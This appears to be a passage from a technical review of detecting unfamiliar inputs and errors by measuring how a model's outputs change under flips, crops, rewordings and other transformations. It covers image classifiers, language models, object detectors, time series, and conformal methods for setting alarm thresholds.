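$$E(x) = -T\log \sum_k \exp\left(\frac{z_k(x) - \mu_k}{T}\right)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average raw output for class $k$ on ordinary images and $T$ is a temperature. Subtracting the average corrects for classes that always receive high outputs. The energy is high when the corrected outputs are low for every class.

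Gursoy and Mansard put the three components on a common scale using at most 5,000 ordinary ImageNet images. They then weight them separately for each input, so that one very abnormal signal is not diluted by two normal ones. Each component has a cut-off, set at the 90th percentile of its scores on ordinary images for energy and at the 70th for the other two. If $r_j$ is the amount by which component $j$ exceeds its cut-off, or zero if it does not, its weight is

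$$w_j = \frac{\exp(r_j/0.6)}{\sum_i \exp(r_i/0.6)}$$

Suppose the energy, boundary and consistency scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the cut-offs are 1.3, 0.5 and 0.5. Only consistency exceeds its cut-off, by 2.0, so it gets 93% of the weight. The final score is about 2.35, whereas an unweighted average would be 1.03.

Gursoy and Mansard also tested each component on its own. JS divergence, the best of their disagreement measures, had an average AUROC of 78.7% across 20 combinations of network and OOD collection. Maximum softmax probability averaged 83.3% across the same combinations. JS divergence had the higher AUROC in only one of them.

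The two are closer at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, where JS divergence falsely flags an average of 54% of ordinary images and maximum softmax probability flags 56%. Neither would be usable at that setting if a person had to review each alarm.

The main comparison between detectors gives the near and far groups equal weight, which lowers the figure for JS divergence from 78.7% to 77.9%. The table uses this weighting throughout. CADRef, the best of the 15 competing detectors, compares an image's internal features with those typical of the training classes.

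| Network | JS divergence alone | Maximum softmax probability | TriScore | CADRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 80.6% | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| RegNet | 82.6% | 87.1% | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.2% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 85.2% |
| Swin-T | 75.9% | 81.5% | 81.4% | 85.4% |
| Average | 77.9% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 87.1% |

Seven of the 15 rival methods had a higher average than TriScore. CADRef also took half as long as TriScore in the timing test on CIFAR-10, although it needs the training images during setup and TriScore does not. Gursoy and Mansard attribute the gap to the information about training features that CADRef and similar methods use.

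The gap is clearest on photographs of textures. On ResNet-50, CADRef separated them from ImageNet images with an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 72.4% for JS divergence. One likely reason is that a picture of woven fabric looks much the same after a flip or a mild crop, so the network's prediction tends to stay the same. Gursoy and Mansard list transformations better suited to textures as future work.

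### How much disagreement adds to the combination

Gursoy and Mansard also tested every combination of the components. Energy and boundary distance together averaged 81.9%. Adding consistency with equal weights raised this to 82.9% and lowered the share of ordinary images flagged at the 95% setting from 58.9% to 53.5%. The per-input weighting did not improve on equal weights for unaltered photographs.

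This one-point gain is uncertain because the table of combinations and the table of isolated components give different figures for the same components. The difference is small for consistency alone, 79.0% against 78.7%. For boundary distance, the table of combinations gives 76.8%, but the isolated results average 83.5% under the same weighting, which is higher than the full detector's 82.7%. Whether combining the three signals helps at all on unaltered photographs therefore depends on which table is right about boundary distance.

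Gursoy and Mansard designed TriScore mainly to detect adversarial images. On these, it had the highest average AUROC on all four networks, between 62% and 72% over ten kinds of attack. The attacks targeted the classifier and were not designed to evade the detector. Even so, at a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images, TriScore caught only 13% of the adversarial images on ResNet-50, 11% on RegNet and less than 7% on each transformer.

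### A mostly negative test against confidence

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, also from October 2026, tests whether disagreement adds information to the original output for detecting classification errors, rather than OOD inputs. Its score combines how often the predicted label stays the same under six mild transformations (rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression) with how much the top probability shifts. Over 201 evaluations, this score detected errors on clean images less well than maximum softmax probability in every model family. For convolutional networks whose trained features were left unchanged, its AUROC was 5.7 points lower, and it required 8 to 15 times the computation.

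The paper explains this with an inequality. Let $m$ be the gap between the two highest raw outputs for the original image, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes that a transformation causes in the raw outputs. If the transformation changes the label, then

$$m \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

For example, the label of an image with a gap of 3 can change only if $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is at least 2.1. Because the original output already contains the gap, disagreement can reveal an error only if the outputs for wrongly classified images move further than those for correctly classified images with the same gap. Among clean images with similar gaps, the size of the movement barely separated errors from correct answers (AUROC 51.5%).

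In the toy model above, this means that the noise $s$ is nearly the same for right and wrong answers on familiar images, so the chance that the predicted label changes ranks those answers much as confidence does. $s$ could still be larger on unfamiliar images, which OOD detection needs, but the one-point gain in TriScore's combinations suggests that any such difference is small for flips and crops.

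Disagreement did add information in two settings where confidence is misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, it detected errors better than the gap did, though a detector fitted to some kinds of image damage lost this advantage on others. The effect was larger on adversarial images, even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. The disagreement score separated these images from clean ones with an AUROC of 83%, compared with 37% for maximum softmax probability. An AUROC below 50% means the classifier tended to be more confident on the altered images than on the clean ones.

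JS divergence performed much worse against the same type of attack in Gursoy and Mansard's tests, with AUROCs between 55% and 69%. Their attack could change pixels by twice as much, and they used a flip and a crop instead of six transformations that include noise, blur and compression. The networks also differed, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

### Endoscopy images

A test on medical images gave small and inconsistent gains. Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *TTA-OOD*, trained two networks to recognise three healthy landmarks of the digestive tract. Their OOD images showed inflammation, polyps, ulcerative colitis and two stages of polyp removal. They expected a flip or colour change to shift the networks' internal features more for these images than for healthy ones.

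However, they did not score each image by that shift. They altered the images, applied one of six existing detectors to them and compared the AUROC with that for unaltered images. The experiment therefore tests whether existing scores work better on altered images, which is only indirect evidence about disagreement.

With the smaller network, ResNet-18, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 87.6% on unaltered images and 87.6% to 88.0% on altered ones. With the other network, a small transformer, a vertical flip combined with colour changes raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 87.1%, but a horizontal flip lowered it to 85.2%. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training classes, did worse on the transformer with each of the seven alterations.

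Pokhrel and colleagues conclude that the alterations consistently improve detection, and some of their threshold results support this more strongly than the AUROCs. For ViM, a detector that uses both features and outputs, FPR95 on the transformer improved from 26.3% to 20.3% with both flips and colour changes, though the AUROC fell slightly. But the best alteration depended on the network, the detector and the measure, and a clinic without images of unknown conditions could not tell which one to use. The test also included only 600 healthy images, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

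### Training methods that weaken detection

A more accurate classifier is not necessarily a better basis for OOD detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet by different methods, using 21 detectors and eight OOD collections. Average detection improved with accuracy up to the standard model's 76%, then declined slightly among the more accurate models. Two detectors that modify internal activations declined markedly, while some others hardly changed.

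In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (ICCV 2025), Xiong, Xu and Yao traced a similar decline to particular training steps. They first compared two ResNet-50 models from torchvision, a widely used library of ready-made models. The newer model is more accurate than the older one (80.9% against 76.2%), but its AUROC was lower (72.8% against 83.0%) when they used the highest raw output as the OOD score. They then trained smaller networks, making one change to the training method at a time.

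Two augmentations that alter the labels caused most of the harm. Label smoothing spreads a small share of a label such as "100% cat" across all classes. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. Both lower the highest raw output more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which brings the two groups closer together. Augmentations that alter only the image, such as erasing a patch or changing the brightness, had little effect. Retraining just the last layer without label smoothing or mixup restored the AUROC of the newer ResNet-50 to 83.1%.

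Neither study tested a detector that measures disagreement across flips or crops, so the finding may not apply to one. Image-only augmentations could matter more for such a detector, because they help train a network to give stable predictions. Anyone who replaces a classifier with a more accurate version should at least retest the OOD detector.

### Misses and false alarms

Disagreement misses any unfamiliar image to which the classifier gives the same wrong answer every time. Gursoy and Mansard's result for label changes allows a rough estimate of how common this is. For a yes-or-no alarm, an AUROC of 63% means the alarm goes off for about 27 percentage points more of the OOD images than of ordinary ones. Since the flip and the crop each change the label of only 3% to 14% of ordinary images, probably more than half of the OOD images kept their label under both.

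Stable errors also occur on data the classifier was trained for. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* compares each model's accuracy with its average consistency. On OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, consistency was far higher than accuracy, so many wrong answers stayed the same under all the transformations. Training a network from scratch on the scans did not remove the problem. About 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy came from a difference in how common each diagnosis was in the training and test images. A classifier trained on images where one diagnosis is common may keep predicting it however the scan is altered.

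False alarms come mainly from difficult ordinary images. On ResNet-50, the crop alone changed the label of about 14% of ordinary images, so an alarm triggered by any label change would wrongly flag at least that many. JS divergence doesn't use such a fixed rule, but it responds to much the same images. It ranked ordinary photographs much as the boundary component did (correlations of 0.68 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the boundary component detects misclassified ImageNet photographs fairly well.

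A badly chosen transformation worsens detection by removing information that the classifier needs. In Bahat and Shakhnarovich's test on STL-10, the divergence caused by converting an image to greyscale detected errors with an AUROC of only 70.8%, ten points lower than the divergence caused by flipping it. In Pokhrel and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18, inverting the colours of endoscopy images, a change no camera would produce, lowered the AUROC of the highest raw output from 86.0% to 82.3%.

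An attacker who knows how the detector works can often craft inputs that fool the classifier and escape detection, as Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge for TriScore.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object to OOD detection as the goal of runtime monitors, which check a network's predictions during use and reject unsafe ones. They argue that a monitor should reject wrong predictions, and that an input's resemblance to the training data matters only as a clue to whether the prediction is wrong. Even a detector that identified every unfamiliar input would accept errors on familiar inputs and reject correct predictions on unfamiliar ones.

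They illustrate the second problem with a classifier that is right on 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images. Its accuracy drops to 80.4% when the brightness is doubled, 55.2% when tripled and 37.9% when quadrupled. No point on this scale clearly marks where the images become OOD. If doubled brightness counted as OOD, a perfect detector would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one.

To measure the first problem, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector using each image's known origin. They paired each of three familiar datasets with three sources of unknown classes, three kinds of image damage and three kinds of adversarial attack, and tested two networks on each pairing, for a total of 54 scenarios. In the 18 scenarios with unknown classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images.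 It missed a larger share in the scenarios with damaged or adversarial images.

The share of errors that an OOD detector can stop depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose the CIFAR-10 classifier above receives 10,000 images, 100 of which show unknown objects. It gets all 100 wrong, along with about 624 of the 9,900 familiar images. A perfect OOD detector would stop only 100 of the roughly 724 errors, or about 14%.

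Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in the 54 scenarios and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose internal features fall outside the range seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD images. None of the six monitors used disagreement across transformations. Bahat and Shakhnarovich had already included errors in the goal by counting misclassified familiar images as novel.

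The main reply is that a classifier always mislabels an input from an unknown class, because the correct class is not among its options. Guérin and colleagues concede this. In their scenarios with unknown classes, the perfect OOD detector never rejected a correct answer. Their objection is therefore strongest for covariate shift, where the classifier may still be right. For unknown classes, it shows that OOD detection is insufficient, but not that it flags the wrong inputs.

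The two kinds of error may also call for different responses. In the skin example, a second opinion or a sharper photograph could settle a difficult melanoma case, but neither would help the classifier name a disease not on its list. A single score cannot be relied on to find both kinds of error. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods that were good at OOD detection tended to be worse at finding errors on familiar inputs.

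Tests can distinguish a score's ability to detect unfamiliar images from its ability to detect difficult ones. Krumpl and colleagues calculate one AUROC for separating OOD images from correctly classified familiar images and another for separating OOD images from misclassified familiar images. A score that only tracks difficulty would do well on the first and poorly on the second. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD inputs in tests of error detection, which they say is rarely done.

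## Does the method carry over to language models and other kinds of data?

With a language model, a developer can reword a question, rather than flip or crop an image, and treat conflicting answers as a warning. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that conflicting answers reveal some errors and some ambiguous questions. There is much less evidence that they reveal unfamiliar inputs, partly because "unfamiliar" is hard to define for a language model.

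### Unfamiliar compared with what?

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large share of the public internet, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples for particular tasks. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between ID and OOD inputs as blurred for models trained on so much text. *OODBench* (2026) describes a similar problem for models that handle both images and text, where nobody can confirm that a category is absent from the training data. Researchers have used at least three reference points to decide what counts as OOD.

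**Pretraining text.** *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a small model whose training data has known gaps. It was trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories that should contain no typos, so stories with typos are OOD for it. The paper also treats unusual language styles and jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, as OOD. Showing that such text was missing is much harder for a model trained on the internet.

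For a fine-tuned language model, out-of-distribution (OOD) can mean unlike the fine-tuning data. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe. The recipe is OOD even if the model saw thousands of recipes in pretraining. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a detector that fits this definition. It compares a text's probability under the pretrained model with its probability under the fine-tuned version, and doesn't need reworded versions of the text.

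**Intended use.** *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the distribution to include users' goals, the form of the interaction and the scoring rule. By this definition, a request for medical advice is OOD for a banking assistant, no matter how much medical text the model was trained on. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* uses a narrower version that aims to keep a model within one domain.

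Most experiments on rewording test whether disagreement predicts a wrong answer or an ambiguous question, not whether it predicts that an input is OOD in any of these senses. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about OOD detection.

### From several answers to one score

Free text needs an extra step that image classification does not, because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. A typical procedure has four steps:

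1. Reword the question without changing its meaning, for example from "Who wrote *Dracula*?" to "Which person wrote *Dracula*?"
2. Run the model on each wording, once or several times.
3. Group the answers by meaning. A second model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong together if each implies the other. "Bram Stoker" and "It was Bram Stoker" form one group.
4. Compute a score from the sizes of the groups.

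One such score is entropy, calculated from the share of answers in each group instead of the class probabilities used for images. Suppose a model gives ten answers about the capital of Australia, six of them Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The entropy is 0.90, compared with 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses steps 3 and 4 but omits the rewording. It relies instead on the randomness in how a language model normally picks each word, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) separates this direct sampling from methods that change the input.

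SPUQ, short for "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification", belongs to the second group. It rewords the prompt, inserts extra tokens or rewrites the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. It then measures how similar each new answer $y_i$ is to the original answer $y_0$, and gives more weight to prompts $x_i$ that stay close to the original $x_0$:

$$C = \frac{\sum_i s(y_0,y_i)\,s(x_0,x_i)}{\sum_i s(x_0,x_i)}$$

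Here $s$ is a similarity between texts, and a low $C$ means high disagreement. Suppose two close rewordings (similarity 0.9) leave the answer unchanged, and a looser one (0.6) produces an answer whose similarity to the original answer is 0.2. $C$ is 0.80, compared with 0.73 without the weights. Wang and Zhang warn that similar answers can differ in a crucial detail, such as a date.

*Inv-Entropy* (2025) justifies changing the input by arguing that an ideal model would respond the same way to all equivalent wordings, which is much the same argument as for images.

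Random sampling and rewording can produce the same overall entropy for different reasons:

| | Answers to wording A | Answers to wording B | Average entropy within a wording | Entropy of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 5 Canberra, 5 Sydney | 5 Canberra, 5 Sydney | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Effect of wording | 10 Canberra | 10 Sydney | 0 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy would detect the first problem but miss the second, where repeated sampling from any one wording always produces the same answer. Subtracting the fourth column from the fifth gives the effect of wording, which is 0 in the first row and 0.69 in the second. SPUQ can change both the prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choices are. When it changes both, its score mixes the effects of wording and random sampling.

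Temperature also affects how well the score works. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) studied models that issue commands to other software. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced the AUROC of a form of semantic entropy by up to 9 points, while raising the number of samples from 10 to 30 increased it by only about 1 to 3 points.

### How often wording alone changes the result

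In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They removed random variation by having each model always choose the most likely next word. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings. A filter removed near-copies, and two automatic checks removed rewordings that changed the meaning.

The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. A question has mixed results if its wordings led to at least two different labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect".

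| Benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Average accuracy over wordings | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 8% |

Average accuracy hides much of the instability because some rewordings turn wrong answers into right ones while others do the reverse. Faulty rewordings may explain some of the mixed results, but human annotators checked about 1,250 question pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% of them matched, depending on the dataset. Stricter automatic checks did not change the conclusions.

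A model can give stable results without knowing the answer. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 0.9% of SimpleQA questions, yet only 4% of questions had mixed results. In a related test on part of SimpleQA, it declined to answer 95% of the time. Such repeated refusals would produce a low disagreement score, so the input would be classed as familiar.

Unstable answers do not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on questions that a model answers correctly in their original form but incorrectly after rewording. The model may well have learned these facts but fail to produce them reliably.

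### Rewordings that settle an ambiguity

A language model has to interpret a question in order to reword it. If the question is "When did the team win the championship?", the reworded version may name a particular team, removing the ambiguity that would have made the answers differ.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (*Detect Before You Disambiguate*, 2026) tested this on AQuA, a set of questions about photographs. Some of the questions could refer to more than one object. Disagreement separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 70.8% when the rewordings were small changes to single words. The AUROC fell to 63.7% when a language model paraphrased the questions freely, about the same as sampling answers to the original question alone (64.4%).

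Their safer alternative is a fixed list of rules that require no understanding of the question:

- replace a word with a common synonym from a dictionary
- expand or contract a phrase, as in "who's" and "who is"
- add a neutral opening such as "According to the passage"
- replace "when" with "at what time"

These rules worked better on AQuA when a simple program applied them (AUROC 75.5%) than when a language model did (71.5%).

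Across four datasets, the rule-based detector averaged between 62% and 64% on three groups of models, three to seven points above the best of the baselines, which included semantic entropy. It was close to chance for two of the three models when each question came with a long Wikipedia passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that the passage leads the model to settle on one reading. Retrieving documents before answering could hide ambiguity in the same way.

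On AQuA, the detector wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear questions for one model. Of those 46, 22 asked it to count objects, and the answers varied because the task was difficult. Disagreement can therefore come from an ambiguous, hard or unfamiliar question, and the score does not distinguish between these causes.

Machine rewording can itself cause a distribution shift, even if the meaning stays the same. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B produce a short list of plausible options for each multiple-choice question. They calibrated a threshold on human-written questions so that the list would contain the correct option 90% of the time. With a score adapted from SPUQ, the rate fell to between 85% and 88% on five benchmarks when a language model reworded only the test questions, but was close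 to 90% when the calibration questions were reworded too.

### Does disagreement reveal unfamiliar text or wrong answers?

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) comes closest to testing unfamiliarity directly. It compared how consistently models answered paraphrased questions about sentences from their pretraining data and about sentences they had not seen, and found no difference. For all models but one, answer probabilities under different wordings were only weakly correlated (below 0.2), even for the pretraining sentences.

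This is evidence against using paraphrase disagreement to tell whether a model has seen a particular text. It is weaker evidence against using disagreement to detect a new kind of text, because an unseen sentence can still closely resemble the training data.

The evidence on errors is stronger, though most of it comes from repeated sampling rather than rewording. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compared semantic entropy with the probability that the model gave its own answer. The AUROCs for Llama 3.2 3B were:

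| Questions | Model's accuracy | Semantic entropy | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 64% | 88% | 66% |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | 48% | 74% | 66% |
| Medical (MedicalQA) | 22% | 69% | 69% |

Semantic entropy lost its advantage on the questions the model answered worst. The results for Qwen3 4B fell in the same way, from 84% on trivia to 65% on medical questions. If specialised questions are also less familiar to the model, the signal weakens where it would be most needed for OOD detection.

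Simpler methods sometimes do as well as semantic entropy. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), a baseline that uses only short word sequences had an AUROC of 84% on Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 69% for semantic entropy. On Qwen2.5 3B, semantic entropy was slightly ahead, at 89% to 87%. Each model answered at most 12 of 200 questions correctly, so these differences are very uncertain.

Disagreement may be more useful when combined with other signals. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 60% for semantic entropy alone and 82% for a detector that combines it with 30 other features, including stability under paraphrase. With so many features, the gain cannot be attributed to paraphrase stability. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods on four models and found none that was best in every setting, although methods that combine several signals did well in most.

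### Models that are consistently wrong

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy distinguished inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 88%. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 46%, slightly worse than chance.

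That failure follows almost directly from the definition, because answers that all agree have zero entropy, and no correct answer can score lower. Among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. These models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

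Some of these errors may come from strong associations in the training data. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that consistency across five answers detected false statements with an AUROC of about 84% when the statements had little basis in what the model had learned about the subject. The AUROC was 62% when the false statements came from learned associations, because the model recalled them in much the same way as facts.

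Step-by-step reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else. On MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model agreed rose from 30% to 49% with reasoning. This chance rose in all ten such comparisons. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so there were fewer errors, but disagreement would be less likely to reveal those that remained.

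Althoubi also cites an experiment by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The figure is approximate because the data came from separate runs by students and the exact model versions were not recorded.

All these tests repeated the same prompt. Rewording it might expose some of the errors, since Faghih and colleagues saw results change with the wording even without random sampling. Comparing different models is another option. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

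### Object detection

An object detector draws boxes around objects such as cars, so a disagreement score has to compare positions as well as labels. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares the boxes that a detector draws on nine versions of an image, altered by mild changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness, noise and colour. The team avoided flips and crops because these move the objects, so correct boxes would no longer overlap.

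The overlap between two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For each box in version $i$, the method finds the largest overlap $\Omega'_{ij}$ with any box in version $j$, counting anything below 0.5 as zero. It adds these values, divides by a count of objects $\kappa_i$, and averages over all ordered pairs of the $M$ versions:

$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{\kappa_i}\sum_k \max_l \Omega'_{ij}(k,l), \qquad \text{CCS} = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\gamma_{ij}$$

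In an example with three versions, the detector finds two objects in each of the first two versions and one in the third. The boxes in the first version overlap those in the second by 0.56 and 0.50. The box in the third overlaps one box in the second by 0.59 and one in the first by 0.47, but the 0.47 counts as zero. If $\kappa_i$ is the number of boxes in version $i$, the score is 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

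Manoharan and colleagues used the score to decide which of two detectors did better on each of 1,000 street images. It agreed with F1, a standard accuracy measure that requires labelled images, on 93% of the 178 images where the detectors differed by more than 0.15 on both measures. They did not count the other images. They chose the 0.15 margin partly by examining the disagreements that remained, so the 93% may overstate the agreement.

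The experiment did not test whether low scores identify OOD images. The score may also fail to reflect a car that the detector misses in every version of the image. An image with no detected objects scores zero, so a correctly analysed empty road gets the same score as a complete failure.

### Time series and audio

Harmless changes are harder to identify for time series, such as readings from a heart monitor or a factory sensor. Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025), in *TS-OOD*, point out that the data come from such different sources that no general rule says which changes preserve the label. Each of the seven transformations they describe could alter the correct answer in some application:

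| Transformation | Effect | Could change the answer if |
|---|---|---|
| Jittering | adds random noise | the classes differ in small fluctuations |
| Magnitude warping | smoothly varies the size of the signal | the height of a peak matters |
| Window warping | speeds up or slows down a section | rhythm matters, as in a heartbeat |
| Permutation | reorders sections | order matters, as in a spoken word |
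| Resizing | crops the signal and stretches the rest | the crop removes the decisive event |
| Flipping | reverses time | direction matters, as in a hand gesture |
| Time masking | removes some readings | the decisive event is brief |

Gungor and colleagues trained classifiers with these transformations, then applied existing OOD detectors to the classifiers. On a dataset of hand movements, the average AUROC was 76% after training with magnitude warping and 61% with jittering. The ranking changed from one dataset to another, so a transformation that works for one sensor may not work for another. They did not measure disagreement between transformed versions of an input at test time.

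CODiT, a 2023 method from Kaur and colleagues, bases its OOD score on departures from expected behaviour under changes in time. Gungor and colleagues object that earlier tests of time-series methods, including CODiT, took the unfamiliar classes from different datasets. Telling brain signals from heart signals is much easier than recognising a new kind of heartbeat.

For audio, the most direct evidence still comes from the earlier experiments by Kaur and colleagues, which compared a classifier's outputs before and after a transformation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) applied semantic entropy and similar scores to questions about spoken recordings. These scores come from repeated sampling, so they do not show whether altering the recording would help.

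For speech, too, the task determines which changes are harmless. Faint background noise or a small change in volume rarely affects which words a listener hears. A change in pitch usually leaves English words intact, but it can turn one Mandarin word into another and could mislead a system that identifies speakers by voice.

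## How is a threshold set on one dataset, and what does it guarantee?

Turning a disagreement score into an alarm requires a threshold. Developers can set one using a calibration set of only ordinary inputs, with a provable limit on the false-alarm rate. The limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, and only if new ordinary inputs come from the same source as the calibration inputs.

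### The 95th percentile

To get about 5% false alarms, a developer scores a set of ordinary inputs that the model did not see in training and uses the 95th percentile of the scores as the threshold. Suppose a clinic computes the JS divergence across a flip and a crop for 1,000 held-out photographs of the four known diagnoses, and 50 of them score above 0.21. With a threshold of 0.21, the clinic can expect to flag about one in 20 ordinary photographs.

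The photographs need to be held out because a network's answers are usually more stable on images it was trained on. A threshold computed from training images would tend to be too low and would cause too many false alarms on new ordinary photographs.

The AUROC cannot provide this threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores, not their values. FPR95 uses a threshold, but OpenOOD's definition sets it from the OOD images. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that this threshold may then change with every OOD dataset in the benchmark, whereas a deployed system needs a single one.

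A threshold in the ODIN sense is set on in-distribution images. If the evaluation uses the same images, the false-alarm rate is 5% by construction, so the evaluation does not test what the rate would be on new images.

### From a percentile to a p-value

The percentile recipe sets the threshold slightly too low when the calibration set is small. Suppose a developer has 20 calibration scores and uses the 19th smallest as the 95th percentile. A new ordinary input exceeds this threshold if its score is among the two highest of all 21. The probability of that is 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the 5% target.

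A conformal p-value corrects this by counting the new input along with the calibration inputs. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the calibration scores and $s$ the new score, with higher scores for less familiar inputs. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s\}}{n+1}$$

where the second term in the numerator is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one. The detector flags the input if $p \leq \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the intended false-alarm rate.

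The proof requires the $n+1$ scores to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could appear is equally likely. Independent inputs from one source meet this condition, provided the developer fixed the scoring method without using the calibration inputs. The argument then has three steps:

1. If the new input is ID, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking.
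2. Without ties, $p$ is therefore equally likely to be $1/(n+1)$, $2/(n+1)$ and so on up to 1.
3. The number of these values at or below $\alpha$ is $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down. The probability of a false alarm is this number divided by $n+1$, which is at most $\alpha$.

With 199 calibration scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, the detector flags a new input if at most nine calibration scores equal or exceed its own. An ordinary input's score has a probability of exactly 5% of ranking in the top ten of the 200 scores, counting its own. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the model.

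A p-value of 0.03 means that ordinary inputs would get a p-value this low at most 3% of the time, not that this input has a 3% chance of being ordinary.

With $n$ calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a detector with too few inputs can never raise an alarm. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, it needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ inputs, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes for a similar threshold. That is 19 inputs for a 5% rate and 99 for 1%.

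When scores are tied, the false-alarm rate stays within the limit, but the detector can become less sensitive. For example, suppose 14% of calibration images change label under at least one of two transformations. A new image that changes label under just one then gets a p-value of at least 0.14, so the label flip rate cannot flag it at 0.05. JS divergence varies continuously, so it largely avoids this problem.

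### What "on average" hides

The 5% limit applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. In practice, a developer draws only one set, and the false-alarm rate at the resulting threshold may be higher or lower than 5%.

For continuous scores, the distribution of this rate can be derived exactly. Replace each calibration score with the share of all ID inputs that score higher. These shares behave like $n$ independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let $\ell$ be $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down. The detector flags every input that scores above the $\ell$-th highest calibration score, so its false-alarm rate is the $\ell$-th smallest of the shares. This quantity has a known distribution:

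$$\text{false-alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell)$$

The table shows how much the rate varies when the target is 5%.

| Calibration inputs | Distribution of the rate | Range covering 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(1, 19) | 0.1% to 18% |
| 199 | Beta(10, 190) | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 999 | Beta(50, 950) | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 9,999 | Beta(500, 9,500) | 4.6% to 5.4% |

With 199 calibration inputs, the false-alarm rate is above 5% for 46% of calibration sets. A developer whose detector has a false-alarm rate of 8% may therefore have followed the procedure correctly but drawn an unlucky sample.

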